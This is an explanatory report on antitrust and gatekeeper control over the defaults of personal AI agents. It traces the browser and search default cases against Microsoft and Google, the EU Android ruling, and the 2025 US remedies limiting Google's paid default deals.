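# Gatekeeper power over the defaults of personal AI agents

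## What personal agents are and where their defaults are set

A personal AI agent, or personal agent, is an AI system that answers questions and also acts for one user across apps, websites and accounts. It can send an email, fill in a form or buy shoes while the user does something else. Whoever decides which agent comes preset on a phone or in a browser, and which shops and booking sites that agent turns to first, gains some influence over what the user sees and buys. Competition authorities have fought over this kind of influence since the late 1990s, first in browsers and later in search engines and app stores.

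Personal agents became a mass-market product in the second half of 2026. In September, OpenAI launched its version, called Dots, for subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. The company extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. In its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says a Dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or see that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and start a refund request once the user approves.

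Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced its agent, Muse, on 8 September. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and works through a built-in browser that the user can watch. Most people can use the free tier, and heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month. Google first offered its agent, Spark, to subscribers of its Gemini assistant, and in July it was still unavailable in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to Sharma's *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (2026). Li's *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (2026) reports that by October Google was folding Spark into the main Gemini chat, so that users could ask questions and assign tasks in the same window.

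Microsoft sells its assistants and agents under the name Copilot. Apple offers Siri, which it rebuilt in 2026. *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026), a CNN report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes both companies as moving their assistants from answering questions to completing tasks.

### One hotel booking and three levels of default

A default is the option that applies when the user chooses nothing. A personal agent has three kinds. The agent default determines which agent receives a request. The service default determines which search engine, booking site, shop or app the agent turns to first. The action default determines how the agent handles whatever the user left unsaid, including which option it picks and whether it must ask before acting. All three apply to a single request, such as when a user in the US says to a phone, "Get me a hotel in Chicago for Friday and Saturday,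 not too expensive."

The phone has to pass the user's words to some agent, and its maker has usually chosen which one. On iOS 27, the iPhone software that Apple released in 2026, the Siri app opens on Siri, though *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) describes a quick way to switch. Apple has made the Mac's default stricter. The previous version of macOS suggested handing a question to ChatGPT when Siri's software determined that ChatGPT could help. In macOS 27, according to MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026), ChatGPT answers only when the user specifically asks for it, so a user who doesn't ask for ChatGPT stays with Siri. Apple could also allow more choice. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026), a code researcher found private software in iOS 27 that could let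 Claude, Anthropic's assistant, appear inside Siri as ChatGPT does, but Apple decides whether anyone can use it.

Companies other than device makers also set agent defaults. A phone or browser maker may preset another firm's product under a distribution agreement, which usually gives the maker a share of revenue. The owner of a popular app can put an agent inside it. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists WhatsApp, iOS, Android and the web among the places where Muse works. At work, the software supplier and the employer also influence the default. OpenAI, for example, enables Dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise.

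Once an agent has the request, it needs rooms, prices and a way to reserve. The agent's developer sets the default for these, mostly through partnerships and technical connections. Google already takes hotel bookings and payments in the US inside AI Mode, the conversational layer of its search engine. Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel* names ten partners, five booking sites (Expedia, Booking.com, Hotels.com, Priceline and Trip.com) and five hotel groups (Hilton, Marriott, IHG, Choice and Wyndham). An independent hotel that appears on none of the booking sites has no obvious way to reach the agent's users. ChatGPT offers these services as built-in apps, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns ChatGPT Into a Platform Play* lists Booking.com as a launch partner and Expedia as still in a pilot. OpenAI's Nick Turley has acknowledged that it is hard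 to balance hotel or ride apps competing for the same request, according to Hospitality Today's *How ChatGPT evolves into an AI operating system*.

Muse can open websites in its own browser, much as a person would, so it depends less on a list of partners. But PhocusWire reported a travel specialist's complaint that Muse does nothing to solve the industry's old problem of connecting to hotel rates and availability. Some sites also block automated visitors altogether. According to Axios, the restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use such agents.

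Businesses that want agents as customers have to adopt a format that agents can read. *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), a July opinion on AI agents from the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes the two main ones. Under Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a merchant publishes a file declaring what its site can do, such as which services it offers and which payment methods it takes. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, a merchant has to apply to join a programme, which gives whoever runs it a say over who gets in. Merchants that join then submit their catalogues regularly. The authority also cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of web pages in France would let an agent recommend a product reliably. The estimate comes from Mirakl, which sells a remedy for the problem, but even if the true figure were much higher, the few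 connected merchants would have a considerable head start.

The agent now has a list of rooms, but the user has not said which neighbourhood they want, what cancellation terms they would accept or what "not too expensive" means. The agent fills these gaps using its record of past conversations, the developer's instructions and tendencies its model acquired in training. The user can override any of this by being more specific, but few people will specify everything, and the developer's choices determine the rest.

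Permissions are also part of the action default, because they determine whether the user sees a choice before it takes effect. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four possible settings for connected apps. "Always ask" requires consent before ChatGPT reads or changes anything. "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read without consent, "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes, and "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts. The standard account-wide selector does not offer "Allow all actions", and some actions, including purchases, may need additional review. Users can change their own settings, but in a managed workplace the employer's policy takes precedence. At Meta, Muse proposes an action, and separate software called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user.

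Paying for a booking brings in another preset service. Muse pays through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. At the more than one million businesses that, according to Stripe, accept Link, the agent uses the payment method the customer has saved there. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase only. In both cases the customer approves the total in the chat, and Muse never receives the underlying payment details. US subscribers with a Dot approve purchases through OpenAI's own ChatGPT Wallet, and a Dot can sign in to websites with a stored password (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI adopted this arrangement after its earlier Instant Checkout failed. Instant Checkout charged merchants a fee, made frequent errors and attracted few merchants, and OpenAI retired it in March, Fortune (2026) reported in June. At the time of the report, OpenAI and the card network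 Visa were preparing to let users link Visa cards to ChatGPT.

### Why a default may matter more for an agent than for a search page

A search results page also has a default order, and the firm that runs it can put its own services first. But the alternatives stay visible, so a user who distrusts the first hotel can scroll to the fifth or notice that the same room costs less on another site. An agent may return only one hotel. If the user has given it a standing instruction and wide permissions, it may show nothing until it has completed the task.

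The French authority put several hundred shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini to see which sources they cited. It expects a single answer to satisfy a large share of requests. It adds that agents present a limited number of sources and offers, and that developers gain more power over where demand goes by controlling who appears among them. A hotel in sixth place on a search page still gets some customers, but it gets none from an agent that never mentions it, and the user has no way of noticing the omission.

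Approval prompts only partly address this worry. A prompt that shows a hotel and a total lets the user stop a bad purchase, but it doesn't have to show the cheaper or better hotels that the agent passed over. Meta's executives told Axios that a reason to ask for approval less often is that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Asking less often leaves more decisions to the defaults.

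There are still reasons to doubt that agent defaults are something new. A person comparing hotels rarely looks at more than a handful, whereas an agent can check dozens against the user's instructions. If it does so faithfully, it could weaken the advantage of whatever is listed first. Full delegation also remains uncommon. In July the French authority found that agents in France recommended products and then sent buyers to the merchant's own site to confirm and pay. Agents supplied less than 5% of traffic to shopping sites there, although Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, the English summary of the opinion, projects 20 to 25% by 2030. The case for treating agent defaults as new therefore gets stronger as users delegate more, because someone who asks an agent for five hotels and picks one is in nearly the same position as someone using a search page.

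### Market shares, user numbers and preset agents

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the AI agents sector, according to the French authority. The figure is a worldwide share for May 2026 from the market-data firm Sensor Tower, which the authority took from the French technology site 01net. The authority counts assistants that can only converse as AI agents, and it doesn't state whether Sensor Tower measured users, visits or something else. The share is good evidence that the three firms dominate AI assistants in general, but weak evidence about who leads in booking and buying. It also doesn't show the balance among the three, which has been shifting. ChatGPT had lost its majority for the first time, according to 01net's headline.

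User numbers are very large for chat but still modest for delegation. CTV News reported that OpenAI announced in August that it had passed one billion active users, and Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, quotes an OpenAI product lead who put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users on 2 November. Google reported more than 900 million users for Gemini in May, but that count is monthly, which is a looser measure than weekly use. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week in the first weeks after its launch, which was only in the US. OpenAI has published no comparable count for Dots, which personal accounts can use only on a paid plan; in March the company had about 50 million subscribers of all kinds.

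The firms that own devices and popular software have a ready way to close the gap. BNN Bloomberg reported an estimate from the research firm Omdia that Apple and Google account for roughly 5 billion active phones. Google builds Gemini into Android, its search engine and its office software. Microsoft puts Copilot in Windows, the Edge browser, the Bing search engine and programs such as Word and Outlook. Meta AI, Meta's older assistant, is built into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products connected to the two firms' assistants. The article argues for intervention, and some of the connections are loose, but the lists give a fair idea of the firms' reach.

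OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the three leaders without an operating system or messaging service of their own, which is the best evidence that a preset position does not alone determine success. The French authority accepts this but still regards access to users as a serious barrier, because firms without such products must spend heavily to reach people whom their rivals reach automatically. It is also uncertain whether the success of chatbots will carry over to agents. A chatbot needs only a text box, while an agent needs access to the user's calendar, messages and apps, which the company that controls the phone's operating system can grant or refuse.

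### Terms and legal regimes

A gatekeeper is a firm that other firms must go through to reach users. Apple is a gatekeeper for developers who want their apps on iPhones, and the company behind a widely used agent could become one for hotels. Foreclosure means closing off enough of a market's customers or sales channels that rivals cannot compete effectively. A contract that presets one agent on most new phones might do this, but the same contract with a single small phone brand would not.

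Self-preferencing means ranking or treating one's own service better than rivals', as Google would do if Gemini sent the Chicago request to Google's own hotel service regardless of what others offered. Paid placement means paying to be shown, ranked higher or selected inside a service, as a hotel chain might do to become the agent's first suggestion. Payments under a distribution agreement instead buy the position of default agent. Both self-preferencing and paid placement can lead to steering, which means moving a user's choice toward an option that serves the agent's controller. Meta launched Muse without advertising but told Axios that it was exploring revenue from commerce. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026.

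Three legal regimes are the main constraints on such conduct. One is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, which makes it unlawful to monopolise a market or attempt to. A plaintiff must prove that the firm has monopoly power in a defined market and gained or kept it by excluding rivals, rather than through a better product or luck. The judge designs a remedy only after finding a violation, so years can pass before the conduct changes.

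Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Commission designates very large firms as gatekeepers for particular services, such as an operating system, a browser or a search engine. Each firm must then follow a fixed list of duties, whether or not anyone has shown that a given practice did harm. These duties already affect which agents Europeans can get. Apple cited the DMA when it announced in June 2026 that it would not launch the new Siri on iPhones and iPads in the EU. How far the Act covers AI assistants themselves is still in dispute.

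Under the UK's strategic market status regime, in force since January 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority investigates whether a firm has substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a particular digital activity. If the firm has both, the authority designates it for five years and can write conduct requirements for that firm alone. In October 2025 the authority designated Google in general search, and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms.

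## How firms secured the default position in browsers and search

US courts have twice applied Section 2 of the Sherman Act to contracts over defaults, against Microsoft in 2001 and against Google in 2024. In both cases the court ruled against the company even though users could switch to a rival at any time. Google has appealed, and much of its appeal depends on how broadly the Microsoft ruling applies.

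### Microsoft and the two main routes to a browser

In the mid-1990s, people usually got a web browser preinstalled on a new computer or bundled with their internet provider's software. The leading browser was Netscape's Navigator. Microsoft, whose Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, saw Navigator as a threat because developers could write programs that ran on it instead of directly on Windows. If enough developers had done so, people could have switched to another operating system without giving up their programs.

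Microsoft set out to control both routes to users, computer makers and internet access providers. Its Windows licences forbade computer makers to remove desktop icons, folders or Start menu entries, or to change what appeared when a buyer first turned on the machine, so Microsoft's own browser, Internet Explorer, stayed on the desktop. Makers could install Navigator as well, but few did, because two programs for the same job meant more testing and more support calls. Microsoft gave access providers a place on the Windows desktop, which they badly wanted, and in return they promoted Internet Explorer and limited how many customers received Navigator. Fourteen of the fifteen largest providers in North America signed such deals.

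Microsoft's contracts left gaps for rival browsers, which the U.S. Department of Justice lists in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed in the Google case. Internet access providers could supply another browser to customers who asked for one, up to a cap that varied from 15% to 50% of users. AOL, the largest provider, could link to a customised version of Navigator. Apple had to make Internet Explorer the default on the Mac but could ship other browsers with it. Anyone could also download Navigator.

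The full US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit nevertheless treated the deals with access providers as exclusive. It concluded that Microsoft had kept Netscape out of the channels that brought in many users at low cost. Users could still download Navigator, but in the 1990s that could mean a long wait on a telephone line, and most people already had a working browser. Navigator therefore could not gain enough users to threaten Windows.

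The court also found that Microsoft's contracts involving Java, a technology that lets one program run on many kinds of computer, were exclusive in practice. Microsoft offered software developers early technical information about Windows if they made its version of Java the default in their products, though they could still distribute software that worked with other versions. This part of the ruling is the closest precedent for the later fight over search defaults.

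Two further points from the 2001 decision matter for Google. The court allowed Microsoft to give its browser away and offer internet access providers attractive terms, and objected only to the exclusivity Microsoft got in return. It also did not require the government to prove that Navigator would have broken the Windows monopoly if Microsoft had acted lawfully, because nobody can reliably reconstruct how a young product would have developed. The court asked whether Microsoft's conduct reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to keeping the monopoly.

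### Google's contracts with Apple, phone makers and carriers

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal trial court in Washington ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. General search engines such as Google and Microsoft's Bing try to answer any query, unlike specialized sites such as Expedia and Yelp. Google's share of general search queries in the US rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and its share on mobile devices reached 94.9%. Bing had 6% overall and 1.3% on mobile.

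Most people search from the bar at the top of a browser or the search box on an Android phone's home screen, and the query goes to whichever engine the maker preset. Judge Amit Mehta found that this preset position was by far the most efficient way to reach users. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google paid $26.3 billion for distribution in 2021, almost four times all its other search-related costs combined.

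Google's largest payments went to Apple. Under their first agreement, in 2002, Google licensed its search engine for Apple's Safari browser without sharing revenue, and Apple remained free to preload others. In 2005, Google worried that Yahoo might replace it and began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only preset engine. Apple asked in 2009 and again in 2012 for the option to set a different default while still receiving its share, and Google refused both times. The current agreement dates from 2016, and the firms renewed it in 2021 through 2026. Google paid Apple $20 billion under it in 2022.

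Google's contract with Apple covered every default search setting in Safari on every Apple device, so Apple could not preset a more private search engine even in private browsing mode. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accepted similar terms.

On its Android operating system, Google used its app store to secure the default position. A phone maker that wanted the Google Play Store had to sign a licence called the Mobile Application Distribution Agreement. The licence was free, but it required the maker to put Google's search box on the home screen and preload the Google Search app and the Chrome browser, where Google is the default search engine. Makers could add a second browser and a second search box, but only Samsung did. Other makers thought duplicate apps made a phone worse to use, much as computer makers had been reluctant to install two browsers.

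A second set of contracts closed most of the remaining distribution channels to rivals. Google shared search revenue with Samsung, Motorola and the carriers Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, which agreed in return not to preinstall or promote rival search services. The companies could have sold Android phones without signing, but Judge Mehta concluded that no rational firm would have given up that much revenue.

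Roughly half of all US search queries passed through access points that these contracts covered. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that summarised Google's appeal, gives the split as 28% through Safari and Firefox and 19% on Android devices. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, which Mehta did not count as foreclosed. The covered half includes many people who would have chosen Google if someone had asked them. An economist who testified for the government gave a narrower estimate, that the exclusive defaults would keep 33% of queries from even a much stronger rival.

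### The loop from default to next payment

Mehta found that Google's contracts shut out rivals, and that each round made the next one easier for Google to win.

1. The default brings queries. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices.
2. Queries produce user data. A search engine records which results people click, how long they stay on the results page and whether they come back after following a link.
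3. Data improve quality. They help the engine decide which pages to store, interpret misspelled queries and rank results. Google trained one ranking signal on thirteen months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect the same amount.
4. Quality and volume bring in revenue. Better results attract more users, and more users attract advertisers. Records of which advertisements people click also let the engine choose advertisements that earn more.
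5. Revenue pays for the next default. Google can share more money with Apple or Samsung than a rival can, because it earns more from each query.

A small rival gets few queries, so it learns little, improves slowly, and has less to offer when a contract comes up for renewal. Judge Mehta found that Google's partners renewed without seriously considering another search engine.

Neeva, founded by a former Google executive, is the closest the record comes to a test of whether a rival search engine can succeed without being the default. It raised capital, built its own index of the web and could answer 60% of queries without outside help, but it closed within four years of launching its search engine. Mehta attributed the failure partly to poor access to users. Neeva also relied on subscriptions while every large competitor was free, so being the default might not have saved it.

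Judge Mehta found that Google's payments discouraged Apple from launching a search engine, although Apple had built the capacity to do so. Venture capitalists stayed away from search, and Microsoft limited its investment because it saw little chance of winning a default. Google raised the price of text advertisements, often by 5% to 15% at a time. It also concluded from one of its own studies that it could significantly reduce the quality of its search results without losing search revenue.

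Google argued, among other things, that a browser should work as soon as the user opens it and that revenue shares pay for better browsers. Mehta accepted that people want a working browser but found that this did not require one company to hold every default for years.

### The European case over Android

In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for abusing a dominant position through its Android contracts. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), the Commission objected to three kinds of contract. The first required phone makers to preinstall Google Search and Chrome to get a Play Store licence. The second denied them that licence if they sold devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved. The third gave phone makers and network operators a share of advertising revenue if they preinstalled no competing search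 service on an agreed range of devices.

The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the part of the decision on revenue shares in 2022 and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal and left that fine in place.

Google had argued that the Commission needed to compare the real market with one in which the contracts did not exist. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission did not always have to make that comparison, and that it did not need to prove that the contracts could exclude a rival as efficient as Google. Under its reasoning, a practice in digital markets may be unlawful because it keeps smaller rivals from becoming efficient at all. The Court also accepted that users tend to stay with preinstalled apps, and found that Google had not shown that its quality or users' preferences alone explained their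 behavior.

The revenue-share contracts are no longer part of the infringement, but the judges allowed the lower court to consider them as part of the economic setting in which the preinstallation terms operated. The case concerned Android and did not directly cover Google's payments to Apple, the main subject of the American appeal.

### Google's appeal and the government's answer

Google accepts most of Mehta's account of the facts but argues that it leads to the opposite result. In its opening brief, Google (2026) argues that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it was the best search engine and earned them the most money. Microsoft once offered Apple 100% of the advertising revenue from a Bing default. Apple still expected to earn less, because it thought users would leave Bing for Google and because Bing made less from each search. An Apple executive testified that no price from Microsoft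 could have changed this. Mozilla switched to Yahoo in 2014. Users disliked the change and searched less through the default, and Yahoo added advertisements to recover the revenue. Mozilla eventually went back to Google.

Google's second argument is that its partners were free to deal with its rivals. Apple sells places among Safari's preloaded bookmarks to Bing and Yahoo, and users can change the default in the browser's settings. Apple chose for its own reasons to design Safari with a single preset engine, so Google argues that a contract for that position is no more exclusive than the position itself.

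Google argues that making customers a better offer is competition on the merits, which is lawful however much it harms rivals, while preventing customers from accepting a rival's offer is exclusion. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes the company's October filing: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Google contends that Judge Mehta confused competition with exclusion by asking whether the contracts appeared capable of helping it keep its monopoly. In the Microsoft decision, Google says, the court asked that question about causation only after it had found exclusionary conduct.

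Google also disputes the definition of the market. It earns money only from commercial queries, about a fifth of the total, and competes for these with Amazon, Booking.com and other specialised sites. Google says it would have no monopoly if the market included them. The government replies that consumers use such sites together with a general search engine and can't replace one with the other, since travel sites don't answer medical questions.

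The U.S. Department of Justice relies on the Microsoft case to argue that Google's contracts are exclusive. The D.C. Circuit called Microsoft's contracts exclusive even though its partners could also distribute rivals through inferior channels. The government argues that under Google's rule, a monopolist could make every buyer purchase 99% of its needs from it and still claim that it had no exclusive contracts. It adds that Apple's design doesn't explain the scope of Apple's contract with Google, because Safari needs one default in each search bar but doesn't need the same default in every browsing mode on every device for five years.

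The government responds that Google may not handicap its rivals even if its own product is the best, and it disputes how far quality explains the result. Mehta found that Bing's results on desktop computers matched Google's, and he attributed part of Google's overall advantage to data it gained through the contracts. The government's lawyers also argue that Google's test of exclusion would excuse a monopolist that destroyed its competitors' servers and kidnapped their best engineers, since customers could still accept the best remaining offer.

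Microsoft's failed offer is good evidence that Google would have won an open contest for the Safari default in most years, but it doesn't explain why Google refused Apple's requests for flexibility in 2009 and 2012. A firm that is sure users want its product loses little by letting a partner preset another one on some devices, so Google's refusal suggests that it expected to lose searches. The precedent from United States v. Microsoft also favours the government on whether a default contract can be exclusive when rivals have other ways to reach users.

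Google has a stronger point about measurement, because Mehta never determined how much of its market share came from the contracts and how much from better engineering, an early move into mobile search and Microsoft's mistakes. He found that the contracts contributed significantly to the monopoly but were not the only reason for it. The government argues that the law requires no such calculation, since the loop makes it nearly impossible. If last year's default produced the data behind this year's quality, no one can cleanly separate their effects. This argument is reasonable, but it makes it hard for a successful firm to show that it won fairly, and the appeal judges may want a clearer limit.

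The judges could also rule differently on different contracts. Google has not contested that the Android contracts were exclusive, but it argues that they cover too few queries to support the judgment on their own. The government says that they cover at least 19.4% of the market and that this is enough.

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and its opening brief on 22 May. The government and the states responded on 28 July, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026), and also appealed because Mehta had declined to ban Google's payments for defaults. The two sides later asked the D.C. Circuit to prioritize the case so that it could hear argument as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled argument when the government filed the final version of its brief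 on 21 October.

### Whether the loop would work for agents

The evidence for Mehta's 2024 ruling closed in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his findings on data are about search engines. Each step of the loop needs to be examined separately before anyone applies it to a personal agent.

Defaults probably influence which AI agents people use, as they do with browsers and search, at least for users who have no strong preference. They are a weaker barrier to competitors, given that OpenAI grew without default placement on phones. Google cites this growth in its appeal, where it objects to sharing data with AI developers on the ground that ChatGPT succeeded without such help.

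Using an agent produces data that can improve it for everyone. If many users' agents fail at the payment page of the same hotel, the developer can find the fault and correct it. If users keep rejecting a certain kind of booking at the approval prompt, the developer learns about what people want. A booking that nobody later cancels is arguably a better signal than a click, because it records how the task ended. But these signals are scarce, because few people yet delegate tasks to an agent, while Google Search handles billions of queries a day. Tasks also differ far more than queries do, and some users and most employers will not want a developer to train on their tasks.

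Other data help only the person who supplied them. An agent that remembers a user's budget, allergies and dislike of early flights will make better choices for that user alone. A rival with ten users can learn as much about each of them as one with ten million. The firm that holds the memory still has a real advantage, because its users would find it harder to leave.

An agent's general competence depends much less on data from its users than a search engine's ranking does. Developers train the underlying models on large bodies of text and then on tasks that software, people or other models can grade. A firm with enough money and computing power can do most of this before it has any customers. In search, Mehta found that even a small amount of additional data can noticeably improve an engine that has little. If the same is true of agents, a new agent may need only a modest number of users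 to become competitive, and the harm from exclusive contracts would depend on whether those contracts kept it below that number.

Search scale still affects agents indirectly. An agent looking for a hotel needs a web index and a way to rank results, and Google has the most data for both. A competing developer can build its own at great expense or get results from a search company that may also be its rival. This dependence was one reason to include AI developers in the remedies Mehta ordered in 2025, which require Google to share some search data and results with qualifying competitors.

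The link between quality and revenue is the least settled. A search engine can answer another query at very little cost and often earn money from an advertisement beside the answer. An agent may need many computing steps to finish one errand, so a popular free agent can lose more money as it grows. Subscriptions cover the cost for some users. Advertising in ChatGPT is still new, and the merchant fees of Instant Checkout did not last. Until agents earn reliably from the purchases they arrange, extra users will not necessarily bring in enough money to fund the next distribution contract.

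But Google can buy a default for its agent with income from search rather than from agents. Mehta extended his restrictions to Google's AI products because he feared a repeat of the same contracts. Apple and Google can also preset their own agents on their own systems without paying anyone. A few firms can therefore secure defaults for their agents from the start, whether or not the earlier steps in the loop hold.

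Agents may have a different feedback loop, closer to the one in the Microsoft case, where developers wrote programs for Windows because it had the most users, and users chose Windows because it had the most programs. Merchants similarly have reason to connect their catalogues and payment systems first to the agent with the most customers, and customers will prefer the agent that can complete the most purchases. A common technical standard that any agent could use would weaken this effect, while separate programmes that merchants must join one at a time would strengthen it. With separate programmes, an early lead in distribution could last even if the leading agent did not improve by learning from its users.

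## Limits and bans on paying to be the default

A December 2025 US court judgment limits the terms on which Google may buy default positions for its search engine and AI agent, but not how much it may pay. The federal government and a group of states want the appeals court to reopen the question of payment, because an established firm can usually pay more for a default than any rival.

### Why the incumbent tends to outbid its rivals

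In a hypothetical example, a phone maker with 1,000 users sells the default position to one of two search engines, an incumbent or a rival. If the incumbent is the default, it keeps 900 users and the rival gets 100. If the rival is the default, each has 500, because many people switch back to the incumbent. The incumbent earns $20 per user and the rival earns $12.

| | Revenue if the incumbent is the default | Revenue if the rival is the default | Value of winning |
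|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $18,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Rival | $1,200 | $6,000 | $4,800 |

Whichever company holds the default gets the 400 users who follow it. They are worth $8,000 to the incumbent and $4,800 to the rival, so the rival stops bidding at $4,800. The incumbent wins by paying just over that and keeps almost $3,200 of the gain. It wins because it earns more per user, and it would win even if those 400 users liked the rival's results just as much.

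Google mostly pays a share of its revenue, which makes it harder for the rival to outbid it. The rival takes in $6,000 as the default, so the most it can share with the phone maker is $6,000. The incumbent takes in $18,000 as the default and can beat that offer with slightly more than a third of its revenue. Similarly, Microsoft offered Apple all the advertising revenue from a Bing default, and Apple still expected to earn less than it would with Google.

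The incumbent may also be paying to avoid competition. Suppose a rival with 500 users would improve enough to force the incumbent to cut its advertising prices and earn $18 a user instead of $20. Losing the default would then cost the incumbent $9,000 rather than $8,000, so it would have reason to pay up to $1,000 more without gaining any more users. The rival has no matching reason to bid more, since lower prices would hurt it too. This part of the payment is the antitrust concern, but outsiders can't easily see it because a single payment covers both the users and the avoided competition.

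A rival that earned $21 a user would outbid the incumbent, and one that expected to earn much more in a few years might bid above $4,800 today if investors would cover the loss. Judge Amit Mehta's decision not to ban Google's payments relies partly on AI companies being rivals of this kind.

### What Judge Mehta ordered in 2025

Mehta announced his remedies in the *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). The government had asked for a ban on payments, the sale of the Chrome browser, a possible later sale of Android and a judgment lasting up to ten years. Google had offered to give up exclusive contracts for three years. Mehta refused the payment ban and both sales, and declined to require a choice screen. He ordered Google to share some search data and set a six-year term, to begin 60 days after he entered the judgment.

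The binding terms came on 5 December in the court's *Final Judgment* (2025). They cover Google Search, Chrome, the older Google Assistant and Google's generative AI products, including Gemini, on devices sold in the US. Google may not do any of the following:

- make a licence for the Play Store or any other Google app depend on whether a phone maker installs one of these products;
- pay a phone maker or carrier, or license software to it, on condition that it keeps rival search engines, browsers or AI products off its devices;
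- make payment for one placement depend on any other placement, on the same device or a different one;
- sign a distribution deal for these products that lasts more than one year.

The rule on separate placements is the biggest change from the old contracts. A phone maker can now sell Google the search box on the home screen and sell another company the button that opens an assistant, without losing any of Google's payment for the search box. Under the judgment, each handset counts as a separate device, so two phones of the same model can have different defaults.

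Mehta explained the wording in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), also dated 5 December. Google wanted the rules to cover only conditions written into its agreements. The government feared that Google would then quietly refuse the Play Store to a phone maker that left out Search, although Google denied any such plan. Mehta therefore prohibited the conditions whether or not they are in writing.

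Google also wanted multi-year contracts that its partners could leave each year without a fee. The government replied that Google could discourage them from leaving by raising its payments annually. Mehta chose a fixed end date. Partners had tended to renew without seriously considering anyone else, and he reasoned that knowing the date would give competitors time to prepare a bid.

Google's draft terms would arguably have let Google buy every default in Safari on every Apple device, as long as each deal lasted one year. The final terms let Apple choose the default separately for Safari, Siri, the Spotlight search tool and any private mode on each device. Any deal must also state that Apple may promote rival search engines and AI products.

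Google fought hardest over Gemini. It argued that it had no market power in AI assistants and should be free to require phone makers that wanted Maps or YouTube to take Gemini too. It also said Microsoft did something similar with Copilot. Mehta found no evidence of that, and said the remedy was meant to let others compete, not to keep Google level with them. He applied the same rules to Gemini as to Search so that Google could not repeat with AI the conduct he had found unlawful in search.

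The judgment covers an AI product if one of its principal functions is to answer questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. Gemini clearly qualifies, and the Spark agent presumably does too, now that Google is folding it into the Gemini chat. A Google agent that only managed a calendar or only placed grocery orders might not. The judgment also excludes Chromebooks, where Chrome is part of the operating system, and doesn't stop Google from presetting Gemini on the phones it makes itself.

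In the invented example, these rules replace one auction for all 1,000 phones with many smaller ones, repeated every year. A rival that could never afford to bid for all the phones can bid for 50 of them, or for the private browsing mode, where users may prefer the rival. But the incumbent still earns $20 from a typical user and the rival $12, so the incumbent can outbid the rival in most of the small auctions, as it did in the large one.

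### Why Mehta left the payments legal

Mehta accepted much of the case for a ban. He wrote that it could in theory bring a "much-needed thaw", because phone makers and browser companies would have to look to other search engines for income. It would also deprive Google of some of the revenue it had earned through its unlawful contracts. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, predicted that up to 31% of queries could move to competitors. Mehta found this figure too speculative because it depended on Google's partners switching to a paying rival, and Chipty acknowledged that some might not do so at first.

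His main reason for refusing was that a ban could leave those partners with Google as the default and no payment. Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that Apple would still have to pick Google because it was best for customers. Google would then keep its position and save tens of billions of dollars on payments to Apple alone, which it could use to extend its lead.

The partners could instead switch to a weaker search engine, but Mehta expected them to earn less because some users would go back to Google and rivals would no longer have to beat Google's bid. In the example, the rival could offer far less than its limit of $4,800 if the incumbent weren't bidding against it. Economists for both sides agreed that payments would probably fall, at least in the early years.

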